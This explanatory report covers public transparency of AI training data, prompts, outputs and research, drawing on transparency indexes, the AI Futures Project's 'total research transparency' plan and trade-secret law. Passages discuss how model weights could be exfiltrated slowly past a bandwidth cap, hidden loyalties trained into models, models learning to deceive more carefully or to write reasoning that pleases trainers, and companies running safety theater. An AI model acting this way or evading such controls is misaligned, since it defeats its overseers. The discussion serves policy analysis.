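# Full public transparency about AI inputs and outputs: trade secrets, national security and researcher access

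## What counts as an input, an output and full public transparency

Full public transparency about artificial intelligence (AI) would let anyone see everything that goes into an AI system and everything that comes out of it, without asking permission and with nothing withheld or redacted. Supporters want outsiders to be able to check the most capable ("frontier") systems, which a small number of companies build. Developers, their business customers and governments reply that much of the material is legitimately secret. Part of the disagreement arises because "inputs and outputs" has two meanings. It can refer to what goes into making a model, such as data and code, or to what passes through the model in use, such as a user's question and the answer. The secrets belong to different people in each case, and a good argument for publishing a list of training data may not justify publishing a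 conversation.

### Training and use

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that does arithmetic on them. The weights start out random, so at first the model produces gibberish. The developer then trains it on an enormous collection of text, code and images. At each step, the model predicts the next fragment of a word in a passage, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make that prediction more accurate. After trillions of fragments, the weights encode a good deal of grammar, fact and style. People then write sample answers or rank competing ones, and the developer adjusts the weights toward the answers they preferred. For mathematics and programming, software can check the answers instead. The development inputs are the training data, code, algorithms, computing power and human feedback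 used in this process.

When someone uses the finished model, the weights normally stay fixed. *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law-review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, describes what happens to the user's prompt. It first passes through operational controls such as safety filters. A program on specialized chips then applies the model to the prompt and to a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or business customer wrote beforehand. This produces an answer and usage logs, the stored records of what went in and what came out. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the developer may show, summarize or hide it. Some models work as agents, whose output can trigger tools that search the web, run commands on a computer or send email. The use inputs are the prompt, any attached files and the system prompt, and the outputs are the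 answers, the written reasoning and the actions.

Some developers train new models on their users' conversations, and many train on text that earlier models produced. A prompt or output can therefore become a development input a few months later, and a rule requiring developers to publish all training data would then cover it too.

### Whose secret each item may be

Some of these items may qualify as trade secrets, which are roughly information that is valuable because its owner keeps it secret. Others are confidential for non-commercial reasons.

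| Item | What it is | Whose secret it may be |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text, images, code and human ratings behind the weights | The developer's (the choice and mixture of sources); a data supplier's; a private person's, where the data include personal details |
| Code and algorithms | The programs and methods for training and running the model | The developer's; the state's, if the work is classified |
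| Model weights | The numbers that training produces | The developer's; the state's, for a military or intelligence model |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that precede the user's prompt | The developer's or the business customer's; the state's, in a government system |
| User prompt and files | What a person types or uploads | The customer's; a private person's; the state's, when the user is an official |
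| Answer | The text, image or code that the user receives | Usually the same party's as the prompt, since answers repeat and extend it |
| Written reasoning | The steps that the model writes out before the answer | The customer's, for its content; the developer's, because rivals could train on it |
| Agent actions | Searches, commands, messages and purchases | The customer's; that of anyone whose accounts or systems the agent touches |
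| Test results | Scores and transcripts from trials of the model | The developer's; the state's, where trials concern weapons or cyberattacks |

The first three rows mostly cover the developer's own secrets, which it could choose to disclose. The rows on prompts, answers and actions cover records of other people's secrets, so the developer's consent would do little to settle whether they can be published. Even in the first three rows, the developer does not control everything. Nobel and colleagues stress that many parties shape an AI system: news organizations and academic publishers license their archives, specialist firms label data, and chip designers keep their designs proprietary.

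### How much, to whom and how soon

A disclosure can be more or less full on three scales. One is how much it shows. For training data, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly scoring of AI companies, checks separately whether a company gives the size of its data, the mix of languages, the five largest sources of each type, and a description detailed enough for someone else to rebuild the collection. These checks can be read as increasing levels of disclosure, and releasing the data themselves would be the highest level. For conversations, the levels might run from a count of users, through statistics on topics and redacted transcripts, to the complete logs.

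Another scale is the audience. A record may stay with the developer's staff, or go to a regulator, to researchers selected by the company or a public body, to paying customers, or to everybody. The last scale is time. Publication can be immediate, can wait for a model's release or for a fixed number of years, or can follow only after an accident. Full public transparency in the strict sense means publishing the complete record to everyone immediately. Most real proposals fall short of this on at least one of the three scales, and which one matters a great deal, as an example from ordinary office work can show.

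### A takeover bid under full transparency

Suppose a bank's staff use a commercial model to draft a takeover bid for a client that wants to buy a publicly traded rival. An analyst uploads the client's financing plan and a file of confidential figures about the target, then asks for a letter offering $40 a share and a note on the most the client could offer if the target's board refused. The model works through the figures in its written reasoning, sets a maximum of $46 a share, searches the web for the target's largest shareholders, and writes the letter.

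If everything became public at once, the prompt would reveal the client's plan and its opening price. Traders would buy the target's shares, and $40 might soon look like a poor offer. The target's board would find the $46 ceiling in the reasoning, although it isn't in the letter. The system prompt might contain the bank's own method of valuing companies, which competing banks would want. The file on the target might list the salaries of named employees who never used the model or agreed to anything. Even if somebody deleted the whole conversation, the searches would still reveal the plan. The bank meant to make only the letter public, on a day its client chose.

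A change on one scale would prevent some of this harm but not all of it. Delaying publication by two years would remove most of the harm to a completed deal, but the salaries would still be private information and the valuation method might still be in use. Redacting the names would help less than it seems to, since a reader who knows the industry could probably recognize the target from its revenue. Changing the audience would help more here, since a financial regulator could read the entire record the same afternoon without moving the share price.

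Publishing the development inputs would reveal nothing about the bid unless the developer had trained on the bank's conversations. It would expose the developer's methods and the people and publishers whose work is in the data. Someone could therefore find out whether the model learned from pirated books without reading anyone's merger plans. In the bank's conversation, the model may have invented a figure or praised a bad plan, and the public has some interest in how often that happens across many thousands of tasks. But the public would learn almost nothing about that from this one transcript.

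### Open weights, explainability and accountability

Nobel and colleagues divide an AI system into eight components: computing hardware, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, applications, and human labor. This replaces the choice between "open" and "closed", since each component can be open to its own degree. Different companies also control different components. Public debate often equates transparency with open weights, the release of a model's weights for anyone to download. Nobel and colleagues trace this habit to open-source software, where publishing the source code opened up nearly everything of value, and they complain that American policy documents still equate an open model with an open-weight one. They also define openness more broadly than transparency, to include whether outsiders can use a component and contribute to it as well as inspect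 it.

Open weights let people run and modify a model, but they don't reveal what went into it. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, examines sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A Swiss public consortium did release weights, data and training code together, so it is possible, at least with public money and public supercomputers. Most developers release neither weights nor code. *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), Help Net Security's summary of Stanford's annual AI Index, reports that the most common form of release in 2025 was access through an API, a connection to a model on the company's own servers, and that training code was rarely shared.

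Weights don't fit neatly into a definition based on inputs and outputs. Training produces them and every answer depends on them, but they are neither an ingredient of the model nor something a user receives. If a company published every development input but withheld the weights, an outsider with enough chips could train a close substitute. Few outsiders have the chips, so publishing the inputs still differs in practice from publishing the weights. Releasing weights is also hard to undo. Nobel and colleagues point out that a developer cannot update released copies or enforce safeguards on them, whereas a document about training data doesn't give readers a working system.

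Explainability means being able to say why a model gave a particular answer. Full disclosure would not guarantee it, because the weights are billions of unlabeled numbers and the model's written reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer. Accountability means that someone is held responsible for the result. A company may publish an alarming test result and face no consequences, and a court may hold a company liable based on sealed documents that the public never reads.

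### How much companies disclose now

The best measure of present practice is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which companies build other products. In the latest edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 cover the resources behind the model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The results show that releasing a model's weights is different from disclosing information about it. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, gives DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, although both release their weights. Writer, which does not release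 the weights of its flagship model, came second with 72.

The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. New secrecy explains only part of the fall since 2024, because Wan and colleagues kept just 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several of the others stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Fewer companies filed a report, 7 of the 23 approached compared with 14 of 19 the year before, and the researchers had to assemble the evidence on six companies themselves. Some of the decline does reflect less disclosure, though. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The scores describe flagship models from May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, which newer models have long since replaced.

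Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data. They met 15% of these indicators on average, and eight of the 13 companies met none. The next lowest averages were 25% for usage data, 26% for computing power, and 29% for the model's impact, which includes who uses it and in which products. Some of these subjects concern how a model is made, and others how it is used. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, met none of the indicators on basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture. Companies disclosed much more about their acceptable-use policies (69%), which they have commercial and legal reasons to publish anyway.

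Wan and colleagues attribute most of the spread to company choice, since IBM met every indicator on development resources and Midjourney and Mistral met none. That seems right, but IBM's example is weaker evidence about frontier developers. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and it sells to businesses that want assurances about training data. A developer that has spent far more on a single model has more to lose from telling competitors how it was built. Security is a weaker excuse for withholding information on at least one point, because eight companies described how they protect their weights from theft. They included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for not disclosing information on other indicators.

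A company could score 100 and still fall well short of full public transparency. Wan and colleagues ask for the five largest sources of each kind of data, and for access to the data by a third party, which need not be the public. A company earns the point for system prompts by disclosing one default prompt from one sales channel. They also ask for usage statistics and an anonymized breakdown of queries by category, but no indicator requires companies to publish users' conversations. The bank in the takeover example would be named only if it were among the developer's five largest business users, and its bid would not appear. If a contract forbids a disclosure, the researchers generally still award the point as long as the company is clear about the contract.

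## The proposal to make almost all AI research public

The most detailed plan for opening up frontier AI is in *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI development going disastrously wrong, and the new one describes what the group thinks governments should do instead. Under the plan, the United States and China slow AI down together, so that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, the scenario's date if neither government acts. Axios' *First look* (2026), which reported the plan on 9 July, lists more transparency from AI labs among the plan's main measures, along with slower research and a wider spread of power across companies and countries.

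The group calls the transparency part "total research transparency". Nearly all the algorithms, code, experiments and documentation of every frontier project would become public almost immediately, so the proposal falls short of full public transparency only in how much it discloses. It also depends on the rest of the group's package, called Plan A, in which Washington and Beijing have a working agreement and each government can check how the other uses its AI chips. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo, report that the group puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%.

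### Datacenters and databases

Under the plan, almost all AI chips would be in inspected datacenters, with separate datacenters for research and for serving customers. Inference datacenters would run finished models for customers. Any request could go in, but only verified answers from approved models could come out, which would keep the model weights inside. Companies could train new models and run experiments only in research datacenters. They would still own and operate these datacenters, which would be grouped on campuses, while American and Chinese auditors and monitoring devices checked that each company logged what it did.

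The logs on a research campus would go into two databases. The opaque database would hold some of the training data, some of the training settings, the weights, and the numbers that a model computes internally as it runs. Nobody, including the company's own researchers, could look at it directly. The transparent internal database would hold everything else, such as code, prompts and written reasoning, and people on the campus could read it. A public database outside the boundary would hold a record of all the information that entered or left.

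Suppose a university researcher wants to know whether a company has changed the way it rewards a model during training. She could ask for the relevant code, or have an AI on the campus search the internal database and write her a short report. Either way, she would bid in a continuous auction for bandwidth on the outgoing connection, which carries about 1 megabyte a second for the whole campus. Once her file left the campus, a copy would go into the public database, where anyone could read it for free. She could also rent chips on the campus and run experiments on a half-trained model, with the same access as the company's staff.

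### Could the weights leak through the connection?

The cap on outgoing data protects the weights. One megabyte a second is enough for roughly two novels' worth of text every second, so the algorithms would come out quickly. Weights are much larger. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, or a million megabytes, so a thief with the whole connection would need a million seconds, about 11.6 days, to send it out. But other people would be bidding for the same connection, and a transfer that filled it for a week and a half would be easy to notice. A thief who disguised the weights as ordinary reports and kept to 1% of the traffic would need 100 million seconds, a little over three years.

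Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a sympathetic summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, claims that copying the weights out over the network "would take decades". With a cap of 1 megabyte a second, that is true only if the model is very large or the thief uses very little of the connection. If the thief used the whole connection, the weights would have to fill about 315 terabytes for copying to take ten years. For a 1-terabyte model to take twenty years, the thief would have to use no more than about 0.16% of the connection. The cap gives inspectors time to notice a theft, but it is less useful if they don't watch the outgoing files closely.

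### What would stay secret

Even this plan would not publish what people type into chatbots. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo says "serving customers is different" and that people obviously want privacy when they talk to ChatGPT. His group sorts AI use into three tiers of risk, and the rules on records depend on the tier.

The extreme-risk tier covers AI systems that do AI research, which would run only on the research campuses, under special controls. The high-risk tier covers work such as building robots or chip-making equipment, and research that could help someone engineer a pandemic. These systems would run in the inference datacenters, and the operator would have to log everything the systems did. Everything else is lower risk, including most chatbots and most work in law, medicine and business. The proposal would allow zero data retention for these uses, a contract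 term under which the provider doesn't store the customer's prompts and answers. Filters against misuse would still apply, and only models somewhat behind the frontier could run with true zero retention.

The bank in the takeover example would fall into the lowest tier. It could keep its bid off the record by using a slightly older model. If it insisted on the newest one, some record might remain. Guards might carry that record to a research campus, because the plan has them physically transport all the high-risk logs and some of the lower-risk ones there for safety researchers to study. Whether the bid stays secret would then depend largely on which database receives those logs, since anyone can request material from the transparent internal one. Ajeya Cotra, who discusses the plan on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, interprets it as protecting customer data from both researchers and the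 public. She works at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

### How much would reach secret projects

The group considered three alternatives. Each would also let the two governments verify an agreement, but they would show the public much less.

| Regime | Who sees the research | What leaves the research site | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
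| Total research transparency | Everyone | Almost everything except weights and some data | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site | Reports, partly redacted, that both governments approve; weights for the inference datacenters; the researchers themselves | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave or send messages out | Weights for the inference datacenters | About 14% |
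| Ban on large-scale AI research | Nobody, as there is none | Nothing | Not applicable |

The group is worried about leaks to covert projects, meaning developers who work outside the agreement on hidden chips. The figure for total research transparency is below 100% partly because some progress consists of better datasets, which would stay in the opaque database. The figure for filtered transparency is high because researchers go home and can often remember a good idea well enough to leak it.

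The authors call these estimates very rough, say that they are not security experts, and ask people who are to make their own forecasts, ideally with dates. Dates matter a good deal because a covert project benefits more from getting an algorithm on the day of its discovery than two years later, yet both count as leaks in these percentages. Still, if the estimates are roughly right, publication would give covert projects fewer additional algorithms than one might expect. Nearly half of the algorithms would leak anyway, and publishing them adds about 20 percentage points. To prevent many more leaks, a government would have to confine its best researchers to a guarded site, which is a lot to ask of people who could work elsewhere.

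The AI Futures Project accepts the extra leakage because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects. Its main protection is to stop researchers from developing dangerous new algorithms, since it thinks keeping such algorithms secret from a determined state would be extremely difficult.

### Better rules and more safety researchers

An official who wants to know whether a new training method is safe has few people to ask. The experts with current information mostly work for the company that invented the method, so they have an interest in the answer. Showing the method to rival companies would help, because competitors have a reason to report each other's recklessness, but all of them may prefer weak rules for the industry. If the research were public, any academic or journalist could examine the company's safety case (its written argument that the system is safe enough to build or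 release), and judges could use the same evidence.

Drawing on her experience, Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that outside evaluators, whose reports companies may redact, now have to explain in advance why each fact they want to publish is relevant to a particular risk. This makes it hard to find problems that nobody thought to ask about. With total research transparency, evaluators could start from an open question, such as how the company trains its models, and discuss the answer with anyone.

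But publishing information doesn't give a regulator the staff to act on it. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines an American agency of 200 people that is also dealing with complaints about political bias, persuasive chatbots and an ocean datacenter that harms fish. In this imagined case, an Indian company has published a paper on a new training method but left out the important details, and academics suspect that its model has become smarter. By the time the agency raises the matter, other companies have copied the method and nobody wants a diplomatic fight over it. The commenter doubts that such a system could slow progress by more than a factor of two, and would rather dismantle the factories that make AI chips. The story seems a fair description of how international regulators tend to behave, and the case for better rules assumes an agency that can read all this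 material and act on it.

Another argument for the proposal is that it would let more people contribute to alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In 2026 only a small fraction of those qualified to do this research can study the latest models closely. The rest work at universities, nonprofits or less advanced companies, and more of them could contribute if anyone could rent time on a research campus.

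The AI Futures Project itself raises the main objection, that publicity could encourage "safety theater". Under total research transparency, a company couldn't hide an embarrassing result from testing its model for deception, so it might run fewer such tests and more that it expects to pass. This is a serious drawback, because the company's staff know best where to look for problems. The plan would partly remedy this by letting outsiders run the embarrassing tests on the same models.

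### The race between companies

The group also expects publication to weaken the race to build more capable systems. A company now has a strong reason to look for better algorithms because it can keep them secret and profit from them. If it had to share each discovery immediately, it would have less to gain from looking.

The group's example concerns models' written reasoning, which many researchers think is useful for safety because people can read it. A model might reason more efficiently in strings of internal numbers, which some call "neuralese", but people couldn't easily follow that reasoning. Each company has a reason to investigate neuralese in case a rival develops it first. Under total research transparency, a company could see that no rival was seriously pursuing it. If the company pursued neuralese itself, it would lose the safety benefit for an advantage that its competitors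 would share within days. Under filtered transparency, the company would again be tempted to pursue neuralese, and it may also want to persuade the government that neuralese is harmless.

The objections to this proposal are stronger. A company that uses a method first can still win customers before others have adapted it, even if everyone can read the code. Publication may also attract researchers, many of whom like to publish. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement reports that Romeo, a co-author of the plan, conceded much of this on a podcast and said that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation. Another commenter points out that much of AI's past progress came from open publication. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on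 it. This commenter would make it a crime to spread advanced AI knowledge beyond vetted researchers. Kokotajlo replies that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he is open to them if the political will appears.

The claim about incentives looks like the weakest part of the case. Sharing reduces the profit from a discovery, but it also gives every other laboratory a better starting point. The first effect would outweigh the second only with enforceable limits on research, which the proposal includes.

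Publication could also put careful companies at a disadvantage. If only one developer or one country published its methods, less scrupulous rivals would use them without sharing their own. Companies that guard their research well may also be those that take safety seriously in general, so a disclosure rule could hurt them the most. This problem would be much more serious if companies started publishing one at a time than under Plan A, which would require every frontier project to publish.

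### Cheating and hidden loyalties

An agreement to slow down does little if one side can break it unnoticed. A company planning a forbidden training run might learn the methods of a small, overworked team of auditors and evade them. It would find it harder to predict what thousands of strangers might look for in public logs. Publication would also make vague rules easier to enforce. Many AI companies, for example, say they avoid putting too much pressure on a model's written reasoning during training, because the model might then learn to write what its trainers like to read. As Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence, several have reported applying such pressure by accident. With open logs, competitors and academics could spot it and complain the same day.

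Public logs can only reveal what happens in declared datacenters. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that *AI 2040* expects inspectors to find about 98.5% of existing chips, which leaves 1.5% for a covert project. *AI 2040* calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Every published algorithm would help the project, even though the people running it had stayed outside the agreement. *AI 2040* concedes that a fundamentally new method would immediately reach any covert projects and that nobody could take it back. Ordinary users might also use it dangerously. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *AI 2040* warns that someone could apply a newly published technique to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and make it far more capable than its developer intended.

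Hidden loyalties are a different kind of cheating, in which a developer trains a model to serve someone's interests without telling its users. A company could teach a model to favor its chief executive's politics, or a government could order the company to build in a hidden loyalty. Government auditors might miss the bias or agree with it. The AI Futures Project argues that total research transparency "basically kills this threat", because every step of training would leave a public record.

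That seems too strong. The plan keeps a significant part of the training data in the opaque database, where no person can read it directly. A developer can instill a loyalty through examples in that data as well as through code. Monitors would need a reliable way to check the datasets without reading them, perhaps with an AI that both governments trusted. A public record of the code and experiments would still make the deception harder, because more people would have to overlook it.

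### What computer security suggests about secrecy

A commenter in the same Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040* remarks that total research transparency is close to the opposite of how one protects a computer system from hackers. The commenter concludes that governments should prefer policies they can change later, and publication is permanent. But computer security specialists have long distrusted secrecy. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) examines what AI developers could learn from them.

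The idea goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captures the machine and learns exactly how it works. Only the key, which the user can change, has to stay secret. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding the design may make an attack harder. But people who rely on hiding it become overconfident, and outsiders can't find the flaws. For this reason, the American standards agency NIST chooses new ciphers through public competitions. Each entrant has to publish its full design, and researchers around the world try to break it.

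Much of this also applies to testing AI. A developer that publishes its safety case and test methods invites people to find mistakes in them. Hall and colleagues also recommend borrowing the "threat model", a statement of which attacks a system should withstand and which it isn't designed to stop. AI researchers tend to describe what their methods achieve and say less about the failures those methods don't cover. Openness helps only if somebody looks for mistakes, as the security expert Bruce Schneier has warned about open-source software, and if the developer then fixes them.

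The argument is much weaker as a reason to publish training methods. Developers hide their algorithms mainly to stop others from building equally good models, whereas a bank hides the design of its vault to keep burglars out. The AI Futures Project's plan resembles Kerckhoffs's arrangement, with the algorithms as the public design and the weights as the key. But knowing how a company trained its model helps someone with enough chips produce similar weights, while knowing a cipher's design doesn't help anyone copy another person's key.

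Hall and colleagues identify other differences between AI models and most software. Most software's design is separate from the private data that passes through it, but a model's behavior comes from its training data, so a complete description of the model may expose other people's information. Publishing the measures a developer uses to train or judge a model may also make them less useful, because people start to aim at the measure and neglect what it was meant to track. Flaws may also be harder to fix in a model than in software, and Hall and colleagues cite the AI researcher Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity is therefore a better comparison. People who study dangerous pathogens are more cautious about publishing than those who study software.

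Most security researchers who find a flaw tell the company first, wait while it prepares a repair, and then publish. Hall and colleagues describe wide agreement that disclosure should happen in stages and eventually reach the public. Total research transparency would skip the waiting period for most algorithms. The experience of computer security therefore supports outside scrutiny and eventual publication more than immediate release. Hall and colleagues observe that openness seems not to have crippled the security industry, but a company that sells a product built on a public cipher gives away much less than an AI developer would by publishing the training method that is its main advantage.

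### A very tall order

Cotra thinks total research transparency would be best, and that anything less would make it harder to know whether to trust powerful AI systems. But she calls it "a very tall order". She explains in Planned Obsolescence that some government would have to force the world's most powerful companies to wipe out most of the value of their intellectual property, and that the United States would have to give up a large part of its lead over China. She expects the world will probably have to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors, some working inside the companies.

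Her opinion deserves some weight because METR's job is to develop that limited system, so she has little professional reason to call it second best. Her view on feasibility matches the authors' own odds for Plan A. They expect the leading AI companies and much of the American executive branch to oppose the idea. Rivals already copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers, a practice called distillation, but this gives them far less than the full recipe would. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, which criticizes Plan A, welcomes the aim of letting outsiders understand how companies train AI but is unsure about this method.

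### Publishing prompts and specifications

Much smaller disclosures could happen now. *Make The Prompt Public*, an earlier essay from the AI Futures Project, asks companies to publish their chatbots' system prompts and the documents that set out how their models should behave, which have names such as "model spec" or "constitution". Companies train their models toward the values in these documents. OpenAI and Anthropic have more or less published theirs.

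The essay responded to an incident in 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to answer unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed a rogue employee and published Grok's system prompt. The essay argues that if the prompt had been public all along, nobody could have added a political instruction without outsiders noticing. But the reported wording of the instruction came from Grok, which may have invented it. The essay also admits that the instruction may have entered through a separate tool, in which case a public prompt would not have revealed it.

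Publishing the prompt also does little to stop a patient manipulator, who could train the bias into the model, so the essay asks for the specification too. A company could publish one specification and train on another. To discourage this, the AI Futures Project relies on ordinary fraud law, with protection and rewards for employees who report it. It would let companies black out a dangerous passage, such as a list of bomb-making techniques that the model must not mention, if independent experts confirmed that the passage contained nothing else. It suggests that a country with a big market but no large AI companies could still help, because its rule would push developers to publish worldwide.

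*AI Transparency*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, makes similar demands out of concern about political bias and children's safety. It asks Congress to make the largest developers publish a system specification, and to make frontier developers publish their safety plans, test methods and results, and serious security incidents. Companies would still choose their models' values, but the disclosures would let customers avoid a model whose values they disliked, and courts could compare a company's precautions with those that others in the industry had disclosed.

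Two of the brief's examples show what such documents might achieve. In August 2025 a whistleblower leaked Meta's internal specification, which permitted chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and Meta removed those passages after journalists asked about them. A published specification might have exposed the rule much earlier. The parents of a teenager who killed himself sued OpenAI. According to the lawsuit, the company's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and OpenAI had done nothing further. The public learned this only because the family's lawyers obtained the records. A published specification would probably not have revealed OpenAI's inaction, which is why the institute also wants companies to report incidents.

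The brief's evidence of political bias supports publishing test results more than publishing specifications. It cites a study in which 23 of 24 language models leaned left on political questionnaires. The institute acknowledges that such a lean can come from the training data or from the people who rate answers, without anyone writing it down, so a company could publish an honest, neutral specification for a biased model. The institute also says that even the best specifications today are not detailed enough for a reader to tell whether the model follows them.

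These demands would harm developers far less than publishing their research would. A competitor who reads a specification learns what the company wants its model to do, but very little about how to train it. Business customers' prompts are more sensitive, like the bank's in the takeover example, but the Grok case concerns a prompt that the developer wrote for its own public chatbot. Incident reports could reveal more about how a company's systems work, though the institute would let companies leave out anything that compromises trade secrets. How much the public learns from these reports would depend on who decides what counts as a trade secret.

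## Developers' trade secrets and training-data disclosure laws

Under American law, information is a trade secret only if it is valuable because other people don't know it, and if its owner has tried to keep it secret. Marking it "confidential" is not enough. The value may be actual or potential, and competitors must not be able to find out the information easily by proper means. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a filing in the main American lawsuit over AI training-data disclosure, takes the two conditions from federal and California statutes.

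The European Union's Directive 2016/943 sets much the same test. The information must be secret, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Information is secret if people who normally deal with that kind of information don't generally know it and can't easily get it, either as a whole or in its exact combination of parts. A combination of publicly known elements can therefore be a trade secret, and American courts accept this too.

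### What would count as a trade secret

AI developers rarely have trouble showing that they took precautions to keep information secret. xAI describes confidentiality clauses for every employee, storage that only approved staff can open, access that expires when a project ends, and simulated break-ins. It is harder to show that a particular item is valuable because it is secret.

Much training data comes from public web pages, whose contents nobody can claim as a secret, but a developer's choice of pages, archives and purchased collections may still be a trade secret. In its filing, xAI gives the example of a company that trains a legal model on Justia or the Government Publishing Office as well as on the courts' own websites. This is a poor example because Justia is a well-known free library of American law, and a rival's engineers would soon think of it. The filing's other example, a privately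 assembled collection of legal briefs, is much better.

The mixture of training data has a stronger claim to trade-secret protection. A developer has to decide how much code, fiction, science and conversation to include, and how often to repeat the best material. It typically settles these proportions by training many smaller models and comparing them, which is expensive, and a rival that learned the proportions could use them immediately. Training algorithms are also good candidates for protection, at least until another laboratory publishes the same idea.

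A developer's own system prompt is a weaker candidate for trade-secret protection. Users can often get a chatbot to repeat its prompt, and a company that publishes one, as xAI did with Grok's, gives up any claim that it is a trade secret.

Failed experiments can also qualify as trade secrets. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the basis for most American states' trade secret laws, expressly mentions costly research proving that a process won't work. If a developer has spent $20 million learning that a new design becomes unstable in large models, a rival that reads the result can avoid that expense. But failures are also what safety researchers would most like to see, for example a case where training meant to stop a model from deceiving people only taught it to deceive more carefully.

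### Publication and confidential disclosure

Trade secret law protects a method only against improper means, such as theft, bribery or breaking a promise of confidence. A competitor that discovers the method independently, or works it out by studying a product it bought, may use it. A patent lets the inventor stop others from using a method for about twenty years in return for publishing it. If the owner of a trade secret or a government publishes it, the protection ends and everyone may use it.

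Developers routinely share secrets with employees, suppliers and regulators without losing trade-secret protection, as long as the recipients have a duty not to pass the information on. xAI cites a court order in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright suit by authors, as evidence that judges regard training data as valuable. The order supports that claim, but it also let the authors' side inspect the data under strict conditions, which shows that a developer can open its training data even to an opponent without losing the secret. The disagreement is therefore mostly about disclosure to the public.

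The EU's Trade Secrets Directive leaves governments free to require the disclosure of information, including trade secrets, in the public interest. American legislatures can also require this, but the Constitution may oblige them to compensate the secrets' owners.

### Monsanto's pesticide data

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court considered whether this protects trade secrets. To sell a pesticide, Monsanto had to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency and hand over its tests of the product's effects on health and the environment. In 1978 Congress allowed the agency to use one company's tests when it considered a competitor's product, though in some cases the competitor had to pay for their use. Congress also allowed the agency to publish much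 of the safety data. Monsanto sued to challenge these provisions.

The Court agreed that trade secrets are property. It then asked whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of confidentiality when it submitted each study. The phrase comes from *Penn Central* (1978) and means that the owner spent money relying on more than a hope that the rules would stay favorable.

Whether Monsanto could claim a taking depended on when it submitted its data. Before October 1972, the pesticide statute did not guarantee confidentiality, so Monsanto had no claim for data submitted by then. From October 1972 until September 1978, the statute let companies mark their trade secrets and barred the agency from disclosing them. If the agency published that material or used it for a competitor, it could owe Monsanto compensation. Monsanto had no claim for data submitted after September 1978,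 because it knew the new rules and could decide whether selling the pesticide was worth the disclosure. The Court refused to block the law even for data from the middle period, because Monsanto could sue the federal government for compensation.

So a company can lose a valuable secret without a constitutional violation if it had fair warning. General trade secret law existed throughout all three periods, but the Court still required a specific promise from the government to find a taking.

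### The ingredients of cigarettes

Tobacco companies did better in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). A Massachusetts law required them to list the ingredients of each brand, apart from tobacco and water, in order of quantity. The state could publish the lists if it concluded that this might reduce health risks. The companies had long given federal officials ingredient lists in confidence, but those lists didn't show which additives went into which brand.

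The federal appeals court for New England struck down the law. Its lead opinion applied the three *Penn Central* factors: the economic damage to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations, and the character of the government's action. Publication would have made it much easier to copy brands whose flavorings the companies had kept secret for decades. The companies had no reason to expect publication, and Massachusetts hadn't shown that reading the lists would make smokers healthier. In a sentence that xAI quotes, the opinion required a state that destroys valuable secrets to show "more than a possible beneficial effect".

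The two cases differ partly because of what the governments offered. Monsanto got a federal registration and, after 1978, knew that the data it submitted could be disclosed. Massachusetts offered the companies only continued access to a market they were already in.

### California's AB 2013

California passed Assembly Bill 2013, or AB 2013, in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main provision, California's *Civil Code section 3111*, covers generative AI systems released since the beginning of 2022 that Californians can use, whether or not they pay. The developer has to post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website. The summary must cover twelve subjects:

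- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets further the system's purpose
- the number of data points, for which the developer may give general ranges
- the types of data points
- whether the data include material under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- whether they contain personal information
- whether they contain aggregate consumer information
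- whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose
- when it collected the data
- when it first used them
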